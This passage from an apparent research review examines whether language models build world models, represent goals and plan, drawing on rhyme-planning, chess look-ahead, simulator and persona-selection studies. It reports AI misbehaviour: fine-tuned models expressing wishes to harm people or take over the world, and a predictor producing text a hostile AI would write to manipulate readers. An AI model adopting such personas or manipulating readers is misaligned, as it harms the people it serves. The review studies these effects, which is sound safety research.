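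This shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but we still can't infer from a network's accuracy that it has learned the forces behind the orbits. The networks that saw more positions predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing a Keplerian network over a Newtonian one. The evidence also comes only from probes, and every star in these data had the same mass, so we don't know how well either network would predict orbits around a heavier star.

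The result also shows how a fine-tuning test can mislead, since a network may contain information about the force that it can't easily reuse from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues' own results on Othello support this. Pretraining on Othello games didn't improve a transformer's scores on the inductive-bias probe (0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained one), but it had clearly taught the network something about the board. After fine-tuning to identify which colour had more discs, the pretrained network was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent.

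One possible explanation is that the probe labels boards at random, so two boards that differ by a single disc may need opposite answers, but a network that represents the board square by square tends to give them the same answer. Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same next moves were legal on both. They suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to predict the next move.

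### The same output from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, which produces a picture of a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing which randomly altered networks to keep. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, which has the same layers, to copy that picture using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error.

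The networks are very different inside. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, the two sides don't match until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one thing is split into unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another.

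Kumar and colleagues consider the objection that the copy might look orderly if we examined combinations of its neurons instead of single ones. But changing the copy's weights in random directions also scrambled its picture, while similar changes to the bred network varied the skull in sensible ways. A more serious doubt is whether we can learn much about language models from this comparison. The bred network grew out of simpler pictures over many generations, with people choosing among the variations. The copy was trained to match one fixed picture, with no benefit from treating both sides alike. A language model can lower its loss by reusing parts of its network. Kumar and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis and don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect.

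Kumar and colleagues offer little evidence from language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The kind of object therefore affected its answers, but these results don't show whether GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding stationery and birds. Kumar and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer in larger models even if the fractures remain, which would make the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

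The skulls do show that even perfect accuracy on every input doesn't determine how a network is organised internally. A difference in organisation appears only when someone alters the network's weights or trains it on something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes fracture as a case where two representations are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. The pressure and needle models of the barometer are related in the same way.

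In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) counts a system as understanding something, to some degree, if its predictions come reliably from an internal model that captures real regularities. By this standard, many networks understand things, but their understanding is spread over fragments that each work locally instead of resting on a few general principles. This description fits the taxi networks well, and it makes asking how far a network's world model extends more useful than asking whether it has one.

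### Tests that separate models from heuristics

Detours can reveal differences between models that don't show up in ordinary tests. Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on two Othello networks that both score well on ordinary tests. The one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Tournament players never reach most legal positions, so a network can predict their moves using rules that work only in sensible games.

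A detour test is fair only if the training data give the network some way to handle the states it ends up in. Otherwise, failure may show only that the data were narrow. Success is more informative, especially when there are too many unusual states for separate rules to cover them all, but it doesn't require a flawless model. The taxi network trained on random routes completed 97 per cent of trips when half its turns were forced, even though it failed half of the compression tests and its implied map was impossible. It probably tracked its location well enough to recover from most detours, without treating all routes to the same place as equivalent.

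Transfer to a new task is a stricter test, because rules for predicting positions are of little use for computing forces. A network that succeeds after a few examples probably had the relevant structure already, but if it fails, researchers need to look inside the network before concluding that the structure is missing. Success in familiar cases is a poor substitute for this test when nobody can check the answer. MIT reports that scientists are already trying to use such predictors to estimate the properties of chemical compounds that nobody has made.

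The SmartVault's predictor would have the same problem, because the search for actions that produce good-looking footage would constantly take it into unusual states. A predictor built from local rules could predict ordinary footage very well and still be wrong about what a strange sequence of actions does to the diamond. In that case, it would contain no knowledge of the tampering to extract.

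## Models of goals and planning inside predictors

Streets and planets have no goals, but the people who write text do. If a predictor models those people, it may come to contain goal-relevant structure, which is internal structure that represents goals, searches for ways to reach them, or steers outputs towards them. Writers often treat evidence for one of these abilities as evidence for the others, so I separate four grades:

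- Representing a goal: the system encodes what another agent is trying to achieve.
- Planning in order to predict: it searches or plans ahead to work out what will come next.
- Steering towards a character's goal: it chooses outputs that serve the goal of a character it is producing.
- Steering towards a goal of its own: it chooses outputs that serve the same goal whichever character it is producing.

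A chess commentator who knows that White wants to trap the black king can work through the possible replies to forecast White's next move without pursuing that goal herself. Her comments don't affect the game, and if White turns out to be playing for a draw, she changes only her forecast.

A novelist who writes a swindler's letter to a widow has to find words that would get the widow's money. The swindler's goal selects the words, though the novelist doesn't want the money, and in the next chapter a detective's goal selects them instead. (The novelist also wants to write a good book. A predictor may have no equivalent of that.)

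An impostor posing as a doctor to steal hospital drugs also plays a character. On most days he says what a doctor would say, so a recording of his ward rounds wouldn't distinguish him from an actor. Changing his role would reveal the difference, because he would still try to get to the drugs cupboard as a porter or an accountant.

A system can have a later grade without an earlier one. A program that ends every fundraising letter with whichever phrase has raised the most money serves the writer's goal without planning anything. Steering towards a goal means changing the outputs to reach the same end when circumstances change, as a burglar does when he tries the window after finding the door locked. An internal representation can affect the output without steering towards a goal, as when a model that represents rain writes about umbrellas.

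### When prediction rewards representing a goal

Beckmann and Queloz point out that a network learns only distinctions that help it predict the next token. Training can therefore reward a network for representing a writer's goals only if those goals affect the text.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models often model the goals and beliefs of the writers whose text they predict. In this account, a writer's beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be produce an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the text. The training data contain only the text, but a network can predict it better by inferring the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, if a text begins to offer evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor has to work out what else its writer is likely to believe.

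Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy.

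That is probably about as accurate as a probe could be. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and the network has read five statements. If the author believes everything, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five statements came from the same set, and nobody could then tell which type of author it was. This limits accuracy to about 98 per cent.

Under the same assumptions, training rewards inferring what the author believes. After five statements from A, the odds are 32 to 1 that the author believes only A, so the next statement comes from A with a probability of about 0.985. A predictor that ignored the author would assign 0.5 and lose almost 1 bit more per statement on articles by authors who believe only A.

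Andreas also set the network's initial state to its average state on articles by A authors. It then produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time, so the representation of the author affects what the network writes. However, these authors have beliefs but no goals, and the network only has to sort articles into three kinds.

Andreas's examples from real text come closer to goals. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas interprets the neuron as representing the reviewer's intention to praise or criticise. It may equally represent the tone of the text, since a reviewer's intention and tone nearly always match.

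He also discusses a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Language models answered truthfully about 38 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt, and 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful. A prompt full of conspiracy theories reduced the figure to below 20 per cent. The models evidently adjusted their answers to the kind of author the prompt suggested, but this is only evidence about behaviour, and a model could do the same by matching writing styles.

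Andreas defines a desire very broadly, as a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about its actions but doesn't depend on what it has observed. By that definition, the skill that Karvonen found represented in a chess network and a habit of opening with the king's pawn are both desires. A stricter test would check whether the represented "goal" predicts different actions in different circumstances, as a real goal does.

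Tests for beliefs need a similar control, because a model might represent only the facts and generate text as if everyone knew them. In an experiment that Andreas describes, Belinda Li and colleagues edited a language model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped generating instructions to pour it out. This shows that the model tracked the beaker, but not that it tracked beliefs separately from facts, because the person in the text had no false beliefs about the beaker. One of Andreas's own examples does include a false belief. GPT-3 wrote that Pat, who has never seen objects fall in a vacuum, expects a bowling ball to land before a leaf, and added that Pat is wrong. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 had Pat predict correctly.

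Two chosen samples can't establish much, though, and they don't show what happens inside the model. Later work on artificial data, such as Ehrlich and colleagues' edits to a transformer's beliefs about two interacting agents, has better controls, but those agents had no goals. A convincing test on language would use many pairs of stories that differ only in whether a character sees someone move the keys. Researchers would then edit the character's belief inside the model and check whether the character looks somewhere else while the narrator still describes the keys in their actual location.

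### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Poetry is convenient for studying planning because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have either written word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

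The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each respond to roughly one concept. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, recounts that the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the middle of the line as well as the end, because the original wording, "like a starving", leads naturally to an animal. In another test, the researchers injected the feature for a chosen word into 25 random poems, and 70 per cent of the lines then ended in that word.

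These edits are strong evidence of planning, since improvisation wouldn't explain why the middle of the line changes. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the whole experiment, because the model and the tools are proprietary. Haiku is also a post-trained model, so we can't tell from this result whether it learned to plan by predicting text.

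Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that question in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 openly downloadable models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base models, which have had only pretraining. For each rhyme sound, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with that ending. To steer the model from one rhyme sound to another, they added the difference between the two averages to its activations at the end of a new first line. In one example, Gemma2 9B completed a couplet without steering by writing "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the rhyme sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

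To test whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word. In every model, the filled-in word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the rhyme sound they were steered toward about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Post-trained models scored higher than base models, but base models also showed the effect. The base model result is the best evidence in this section that learning to predict text can produce some planning by itself.

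One weakness is that steering at the last word of the first line may only change the model's record of which word it has to rhyme with. The model could store that constraint without having chosen an ending. The average over lines ending in "-ight" may encode a topic, such as darkness, as well as the sound.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of planning. A model plans if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Hanna and Ameisen tested post-trained Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue "an accountant". A model needs some information about the noun to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an"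 in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, but did so less reliably when the researchers switched off its features for the planned noun.

On couplets, the same models showed much less backward planning. Steering the rhyme features of the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But with steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme just as easily after the original half-line as after the half-line written under steering, so the steered half-line didn't seem to prepare for that rhyme. Typically, a model wrote most of the line and took the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end.

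In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where in the text models plan a rhyme. In larger models, they could use probes to read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, although the probes had worked well. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line instead.

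Jacopin found the same in four smaller models. Replacing everything at the line break moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it. He takes this to limit where Anthropic's finding applies, not to refute it, which seems right because his models have at most 2.6 billion weights.

Models therefore seem to plan rhymes, but to varying degrees. Most retain information about the required sound as they generate the line, and this influences some of the words before the rhyme. Fewer already represent a specific ending by the line break.

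### Predictable responses and planned ones

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim, that language models plan features of their whole response before they start writing it. The researchers recorded the activations of eight models, four of them base models, after the models had read a prompt but before they had written anything. Small nonlinear probes on these activations predicted how long the response would be, how many reasoning steps it would take, which animal would appear in a story, and whether an answer would be correct. The probes also worked, less accurately, on prompts from other datasets. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their answers, the base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and the post-trained models did only slightly better.

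Dong and colleagues call this planning, and Dubois cites it as evidence that a model has "a rough plan" for its full response. But a response can be predictable without being planned. A teacher can often guess the length of a pupil's answer from the exam question, before the pupil has thought about the question. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that recites the even numbers. A probe could predict its output far in advance, though the task needs no plan.

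They also repeated the animal experiment with an intervention. At every layer, they copied the activations from the end of a prompt that led to one animal into a run on a prompt that led to another. The story switched to the first prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The intervention didn't change the activations at earlier positions, so the model may have stored a plan there. Still, the result is evidence against the probes having found one. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information affects what the model writes.

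### Networks trained to win

The clearest cases of planning inside a network come from games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers switched off the search and studied only the network, a transformer with 109 million weights that processes a position once and assigns a probability to every legal move.

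Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers replaced the activations for the third move's square (h4 in this example) with those from a slightly altered position. On average, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged only 0.55.

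They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, often carried information from the square of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero could reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

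These experiments followed a single line of play in puzzles chosen because they were hard to solve by rules of thumb. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, but that this look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

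Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in an agent that had not been given a model of its environment or a planning procedure. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They used probes to find plans in the agent's activations, watched the plans form, and showed that intervening on them changes the agent's actions. The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations at the same time. During training, the ability to plan appeared together with the ability to benefit from extra computing time before moving.

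Both networks learned to plan by being trained to succeed at a game, so they don't show what prediction alone produces. Leela is a slightly less clear case, because networks of this kind learn to match the moves that a search program prefers in games against itself, and in that sense they predict a planner. But the search looks for winning moves, and each round of training makes the search stronger. Human text contains far more than the results of careful searches, and no comparable process improves it.

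### From representing a goal to planning for it

Leela removes one objection to planning inside a language model. Andreas notes that a network with a fixed number of layers can't, in general, carry out standard planning methods, which explore branching possibilities and may need unlimited computation. That remains true, but Leela's 15 layers are enough to look several moves ahead. A language model can also write out intermediate steps, which lets it do much more computation than a single pass through its layers allows.

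Whether training on text rewards planning is a separate question, and in some cases it does. Suppose the next noun will be "accountant" with a probability of 0.9, and all the alternatives take "a". A predictor that computes this before the article appears gives "an" a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.15 bits when "an" comes next. A predictor that uses only the fact that a fifth of such nouns take "an" has a loss of 2.3 bits.

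The benefit of planning ahead is often much smaller. Many half-lines could lead to "rabbit", so knowing the ending does little to help predict any one word before it. Hanna and Ameisen also mention that if a model fails to predict "an" in pretraining, it still sees "an" in the real text, which makes the noun easier to predict.

A network can also represent a goal without planning how to reach it. Novels often say that a character means to steal a key before she steals it, so the network can predict the theft from what the writer has already revealed. A network that predicts beginners' chess moves gains little from finding the winning move, since beginners often miss it. Representing a goal leads to planning only when the agent's actions depend on working something out, the text doesn't reveal the result in advance, and simpler rules don't predict the actions well enough.

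### From planning to steering

In pretraining, a feature for "rabbit" at the line break is a prediction of the ending a poet has in mind. When the model generates the couplet, there is no poet, and the feature helps make the prediction true by influencing the choice of words that lead to "rabbit".

This is a very modest kind of steering, since it lasts for one line and aims only at a rhyme. To show that a model steers towards a character's goal, researchers would need to show that the goal persists through a longer text and despite obstacles. For example, they could edit a character's aim from robbing a bank to guarding it, block the obvious way of guarding it, and see whether the character finds another. Whether models that produce personas take on goals in this sense is a question about simulators.

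Showing that a system has a goal of its own would require evidence that the same goal lies behind the outputs of many characters. None of the rhyme or probing studies looked for that. Finding a planner inside a network also doesn't show where its plans come from, since a mesa-optimizer and a good forecaster of planners might both contain one. A network may not act on its look-ahead either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

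Even so, a planner inside a predictor could matter for safety before it serves any goal, because later training could reuse it. Andreas regards such reuse as an opportunity. If a language model already maps intentions to text, building an agent that communicates purposefully might only require translating the agent's goals into the model's representation of intentions. In Anthropic's experiment, a small example of this, researchers replaced "rabbit" with "green" and the model wrote towards the new word without further training. Fine-tuning might similarly change the goal given to a planning mechanism while leaving the mechanism mostly unchanged.

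The evidence so far is against models having one general planner, which would be the most worrying case. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and concluded that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that lower their loss most. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. A developer who wanted to redirect such a model would find many small routines, each suited to its own task.

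But the openly downloadable models in these experiments have at most 72 billion weights, and planning increased with size in most of the comparisons, so the strongest current models may have more general mechanisms. Training after pretraining may also create planners. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs encourages planning more, because an early mistake then spoils what follows. Their comparison of base and post-trained models had mixed results. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while only the post-trained ones learned to choose reliably between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on arithmetic. Researchers who find a general planner in a finished agent will therefore need to check whether the pretrained network also has it before attributing it to prediction.

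## Simulators: whether a predictor takes on the goals of what it predicts

A pretrained network will continue a swindler's letter as a swindler would and a detective's report as a detective would. In an influential 2022 account of this behaviour, the pseudonymous writer janus called the network a simulator and the agents in its output simulacra. In janus's analogy, the network resembles a law of physics, and the simulacra resemble people, whose behaviour follows the law but whose goals are their own.

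One of janus's illustrations is a student taking an exam. Everything she does follows the laws of physics, but a wrong answer from her doesn't show that those laws rule out a right one, since another student under the same laws may get it right. A wrong answer or a threat from a language model may likewise be evidence about the character it was producing, and little evidence about what else it could produce. Karvonen's chess network fits this pattern. It played badly after random openings, apparently because it was predicting bad players, and played much better once he added the skill vector.

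Janus also argued against treating the network as an agent that wants to predict well. Such an agent would try to make the text it sees easier to predict. But in pretraining the network's outputs never affect its later inputs, so training can't reward a prediction for its consequences. (Forecasts that change what they forecast raise a separate problem.) A predictor also doesn't favour the characters it produces. If a story has been building up to a villain's downfall, a good predictor gives the downfall a high probability, even if the villain is trying hard to avoid it.

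### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Janus summed up this independence in the prediction orthogonality thesis, the claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The name comes from an older AI safety thesis that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider janus's thesis basically right.

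The argument rests on several premises, and the safest is that log loss scores predictions the same way regardless of whose words the network is predicting. A network lowers its loss by assigning accurate probabilities to the next word, whether the writer is honest or a swindler, and getting better at predicting swindlers does not by itself make the network more dishonest.

A shakier premise is that the trained network is a predictor, even in situations unlike its training. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if we know only that a network was trained to predict, it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs. The taxi networks gave excellent directions until a detour took them somewhere unusual. A language model can create unfamiliar inputs for itself as it generates text. If it writes in a chess commentary that White has lost her queen when she hasn't, it must then continue a commentary that no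 competent author would have written.

The thesis also concerns only what a predictor can simulate, not which agent will appear. A prompt seldom settles who is writing, so a good predictor spreads its probability over the possible authors. Suppose a prompt is the start of a charity appeal, and 95 per cent of such appeals come from honest fundraisers and 5 per cent from swindlers. A swindler is ten times as likely as an honest fundraiser to request payment in gift cards. If the program that picks tokens happens to pick that request, the probability that the author is a swindler rises to (0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95), or 34 per cent. A second equally suspicious sentence raises it to 84 per cent. The text can therefore continue in the voice of a harmful character even though nobody asked for one and the predictor has no preference between the two authors.

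### Predicting a person and being one

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting someone can take more ability than being them, though the simulator picture may suggest that a predictor is at most as capable as the people it simulates. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are 1,024 bits long, multiplying them is easy, but factoring the product is so hard that much of internet security relies on the difficulty. A predictor that can't factor it incurs a loss of about 1,000 bits on the first prime.

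Yudkowsky's other example is a page that lists hashes with the texts they came from. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Ordinary writing has a milder version of this asymmetry. Scientists writing up an experiment report the result they saw, but a predictor has to work it out. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) uses doctors' case notes to make this point against the common belief that a language model can't surpass the cleverest human author.

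The argument also applies to mistakes, since an actress who plays you perfectly has to know which errors you would make but needn't be prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that language models are predictors, not imitators or simulators, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking like humans.

Reviewers of the post objected that it shows only that the training task is prediction, which nobody disputed, and not what kind of system the training produces. They also questioned its claim that the task is harder than being a human, since people can keep getting better at human tasks too. In the comments, Yudkowsky defended the more modest claim that human ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task. That is clearly true, and it refutes the idea of a ceiling, but it doesn't refute janus, who also held that the network can exceed any character it produces and whose idea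 of a simulator fits the actress rather well.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, pointed out that when a system is far from perfect, we can infer little about it from the difficulty of perfect performance. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the encrypted move and plays at random still wins a third of the time, so the game's difficulty doesn't show that this player is good at breaking codes.

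Christiano also raised the seemingly more important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by making that prediction. We could ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, or have it predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He expected models to have both kinds of ability, and copied steps to matter most for economically useful work until models become far better predictors.

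Experiments can't easily show whether a model is copying human reasoning or using other abilities it developed to predict people, because writing out steps also gives the model more computation. The difference matters for safety because people can follow copied reasoning in the text, but abilities that the network uses for prediction and that none of its characters displays are much harder to notice.

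### Chess networks that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a predictor can produce an agent more skilled than anyone in its training data. Like Karvonen, they trained transformers to predict the written records of human chess games from Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. They then played each network against Stockfish to calculate the network's rating.

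The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the predictor's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two moves become 0.98 and 0.02, so the program nearly always picks the likelier move.

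At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500. The gain comes from something like a majority vote. Suppose three players each choose the right move in two-thirds of positions and never blunder in the same position. A perfect predictor of this group gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position. A program that samples from those probabilities is right two-thirds of the time, the same as each player, while one that always picks the most likely move is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of their setting, a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player it learned from.

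Their measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions, presumably those where weak players tend to blunder in different ways. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety among those players, and found that the players' moves did vary less.

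This method can only remove mistakes that people don't share. If two of the three players fall for the same trap, a low temperature makes the network fall for it every time. The researchers say they found no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Still, after this experiment we can't be sure that a simulator will produce only agents like those in its data. Lowering the temperature, a single number outside the network, produced a composite player that nobody had observed.

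### Using a predictor safely

Hubinger and colleagues asked how people might use a very powerful predictor without trusting it as an agent. They describe a language model as predicting what a camera will show. The camera stands for the process that turns events in the world into training text. People write things, websites publish them, and a developer collects and filters the pages. To predict the camera's output well, the network needs some model of both the world and the camera.

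Users control such a predictor by conditioning, which means giving it an observation and asking what would probably accompany it. The simplest way to condition is with a prompt. If the prompt is the title and opening of a research paper, the predictor infers what sort of world would contain that paper and continues the text accordingly. But users can condition only on observations. They can ask for a world where a paper claims to solve a problem, but they can't directly ask for one where the paper is right, just as the SmartVault's operators can't directly check that the diamond is still there.

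An experiment with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, shows how much a model's output depends on the observation it is given. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution, as most articles with that title would. When the researchers added that the text was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that it would present a full solution. The second response was more confident, but there is no reason to think the added context made the model better able to solve the alignment problem.

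*Conditioning Predictive Models* mainly proposes having the predictor predict people doing useful work, such as safety research, in a world without powerful AI. It regards even unusual human authors as fairly safe to imitate. The danger is that the predictor may assign a higher probability to an AI author than to a human one.

An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, the better the output a user requests, the stronger the evidence that its author is an AI. Suppose a predictor estimates that one paper in 1,000 has an AI author, and that a certain breakthrough has a one in a million chance of appearing in a human's paper and a one in 100 chance of appearing in an AI's. If the prompt establishes that the paper contains the breakthrough, the odds are about 10 to 1 that an AI wrote it.

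If some of the AIs that might have written a paper are hostile, the predictor's best guess at the paper could include whatever a hostile AI would put there to manipulate readers. The training data needn't contain text by such an AI, since the predictor only has to consider one possible. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying to act exactly as a malicious superintelligence would. Taking that person's advice would be unwise, even though they are only human.

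Asking a predictor for AI-level work is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist, but dangerous if they are likely to. The method therefore works mainly when it is least needed, unless users can find prompts that get valuable work without making an AI author probable. Carefully labelling the training text with dates and web addresses might help, because users could then specify a time before powerful AI. But if they asked for a breakthrough that was wildly improbable for people at that time, the predictor would still assign more probability to a stranger explanation.

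The argument depends on a predictor that reasons well about where text comes from. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended it with a statement that an AI had written it. This is only suggestive, because OpenAI had trained that version to follow instructions and may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem to grow as more of the web came from AI.

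### The Assistant as a character

People now mostly use post-trained models, so it matters whether post-training preserves the simulator or turns it into something else. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training largely preserves it. In their view, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, by adjusting the network's picture of what the Assistant is like. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic, where all three work, describes talking to its AI as talking to a character in a story the AI generates.

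The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a language model further on simple programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would give the answers in the training examples. Someone who slips security flaws into code without mentioning them is probably incompetent or dishonest, and may be malicious. Training that makes the flawed code more probable therefore also makes a malicious Assistant more probable. The reasoning is the same as with the charity appeal, except that the evidence about the author comes from training examples instead of the prompt.

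If this explanation is right, a model should not become broadly misaligned when the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Other researchers confirmed this by training models on the same code with such requests, a method called inoculation prompting. Since the code is identical with or without the requests, learning to write flawed code can't by itself be what makes a model express hostile wishes.

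The effect also occurs without malice. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 1870s and 1880s. The extra training didn't include that figure. A writer who uses those names is probably writing in the nineteenth century and would give the old number.

Like examples, descriptions can change the Assistant's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

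In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether writing about AI has this effect on a larger scale. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, and extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

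Because the researchers controlled the pretraining text, this is much better evidence than finding that a commercial model resembles a robot from science fiction. It suggests that what a network learns to predict about AI characters influences the AI character it later plays. However, the models are small by current standards, and post-training weakened the effect. The effect might be weaker still in a larger model with much more post-training.

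### What researchers find inside

If the Assistant is one persona among many, a network should represent its traits in the same way as other characters' traits. Marks and colleagues cite several findings that suggest it does. Features extracted from a pretrained network usually still work in the post-trained version, so post-training seems to reuse the network's existing concepts. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude that respond to people being secretive, sarcastic or sycophantic in ordinary text. Amplifying one of these features made the Assistant show the corresponding trait.

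Marks and colleagues report that changes in the Assistant's character during further training also often work through such features. We would expect this if training on insecure code amplified an existing representation of bad characters, and less so if the network had to learn hostility from scratch.

These findings are good evidence about traits but weaker evidence about goals. A model can sound sarcastic without planning anything, and a model that says it wants to take over the world may not act on that, let alone try another way if the obvious one is blocked.

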